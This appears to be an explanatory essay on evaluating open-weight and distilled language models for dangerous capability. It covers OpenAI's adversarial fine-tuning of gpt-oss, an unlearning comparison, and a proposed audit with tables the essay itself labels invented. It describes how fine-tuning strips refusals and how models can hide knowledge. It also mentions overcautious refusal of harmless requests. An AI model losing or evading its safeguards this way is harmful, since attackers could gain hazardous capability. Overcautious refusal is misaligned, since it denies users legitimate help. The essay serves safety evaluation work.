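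TroubleshootingBench is close to an audit test. Scientists wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps if a procedure came from a publication. They then introduced errors and asked what had gone wrong. OpenAI already had a test like this based on published procedures, and added this one on the advice of outside reviewers. With 156 questions, the standard error is about 4 points for a score near the 36.4% threshold, and probably more because each procedure has three questions. A model would have to score well below 36.4% before anyone could be confident that its true score was under the threshold.

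The cybersecurity version had trained on the college-level puzzles in one test, so OpenAI left out its score on that test. On professional-level puzzles, it scored 3 points lower than o3. No model completed any of the five simulated attacks on computer networks without help, so those results cannot show whether fine-tuning made any difference.

OpenAI also compared the biology version with other open-weight models. These came close to it on most tests, so OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the existing danger. The conclusion is more convincing because the other models had not had the same fine-tuning, and similar training would presumably have improved them too.

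OpenAI acknowledges that the exercise gives a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since a better method might have revealed more. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

Shang and colleagues give a small example of why the order of training and testing matters. They compared two ways of removing hazardous biological knowledge from a model. One altered the finished model, and the other distilled a new model from a teacher whose developers had filtered such material out of its pretraining data. The altered model scored 28.1% on a test of this knowledge and the distilled one 31.3%, so the altered model seemed safer. After both were trained on school arithmetic, the altered model scored 36.3% and the distilled one 32.0%. Arithmetic problems don't teach biology, so the altered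 model had probably kept some of the knowledge.

### A plan for one student model

The most direct test for inflated refusal scores in distilled models would compare their scores on a public set of harmful requests with their scores on a newly written or reworded set of equal difficulty. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Budathoki's and Shang's teams both used public sets. OpenAI has replaced an old set of harmful requests, on which its models score nearly full marks, with conversations closer to real use, but it made the new set harder on purpose, so a lower score on it would not be a sign of inflation.

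Suppose a developer has trained a student with 8 billion parameters on lessons, exercises and chat answers from a larger model, and wants to release its parameters. An evaluator with access to both models could start with refusals:

1. **Public test:** 500 harmful requests from published sets.
2. **Audit test:** 500 new requests that match the public ones in subject and seriousness but not in wording, written after both models' training data was collected.
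3. **Control test:** 500 harmless requests that look alarming.
4. **Teacher comparison:** the same three tests for the teacher.
5. **Equal practice:** the same harmless fine-tuning for both models, then all three tests again.

These invented results show how to read the outcome:

| Test | Student | Teacher | Student after practice | Teacher after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public harmful requests refused (%) | 97 | 98 | 93 | 96 |
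| New harmful requests refused (%) | 84 | 95 | 66 | 91 |
| Alarming but harmless requests answered (%) | 71 | 93 | 80 | 94 |

On the public test, the student looks as safe as its teacher. On the new requests, the student's refusal rate is 13 points lower and the teacher's is 3 points lower. If the teacher's drop reflects the difficulty of the new requests, the student's public score is inflated by about 10 points, with a standard error of about 2. If both models had dropped by 13 points, the new requests would probably be harder to recognise as harmful, though both public scores could also be inflated. If neither had dropped, there would be no evidence that the student depended on familiar wording.

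The control test helps explain the drop. This student refuses too few harmful requests and too many harmless ones, so its refusals probably depend on alarming words in the request. If it had answered 93% of the harmless requests, general compliance would be a better explanation. If it had refused the new harmful requests as reliably as its teacher but still refused many harmless ones, it would be overcautious, which is annoying but less dangerous.

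After practice, the student's refusal rate on the new requests falls by 18 points, while the teacher's falls by only 4. Customers who fine-tune this student for ordinary work could unintentionally remove much of its protection. The developer could try on-policy distillation with safety as a target, then repeat the tests with another set of new requests.

Evaluators need separate tests for dangerous capability. The practice for these tests includes training both models to stop refusing. The evaluator does this on secure computers and does not release the retrained models. The audit test has 150 unpublished questions with written answers, and experts score 40% on it. The control test has harmless laboratory problems in the same format.

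| Test | Student as released (%) | Student after fine-tuning (%) | Teacher after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public multiple-choice questions | 68 | 74 | 83 |
| Unpublished written questions | 22 | 35 | 58 |
| Harmless laboratory problems | 50 | 52 | 66 |

Neither the public score of 68% nor the 22% on the unpublished questions is a good guide to how dangerous the model is. The score on the unpublished questions rises by 13 points after fine-tuning, and the evaluator should read the model's original answers to see how many were refusals. If most were, the model had the ability from the start. If few were, the fine-tuning probably taught it something, and an attacker could do the same.

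The student's score of 35% is still below the experts', but the standard error is about 4 points, so the evaluator needs more questions before concluding that the student falls short of them. The student is well below its teacher, so evaluators should not treat the two as equally dangerous. If the student had matched the teacher, it would need any precautions the teacher needs.

The control test shows that the student is much better at harmless laboratory problems than at hazardous ones, even with its refusals removed. It may be able to do the reasoning but lack some of the facts. The evaluator should repeat the unpublished questions with a search tool. If the score stays near 35%, missing facts are probably not the main obstacle. If it rises to 50%, the student can outperform the experts when it has a tool that any attacker would have, and the test without search understated the risk.
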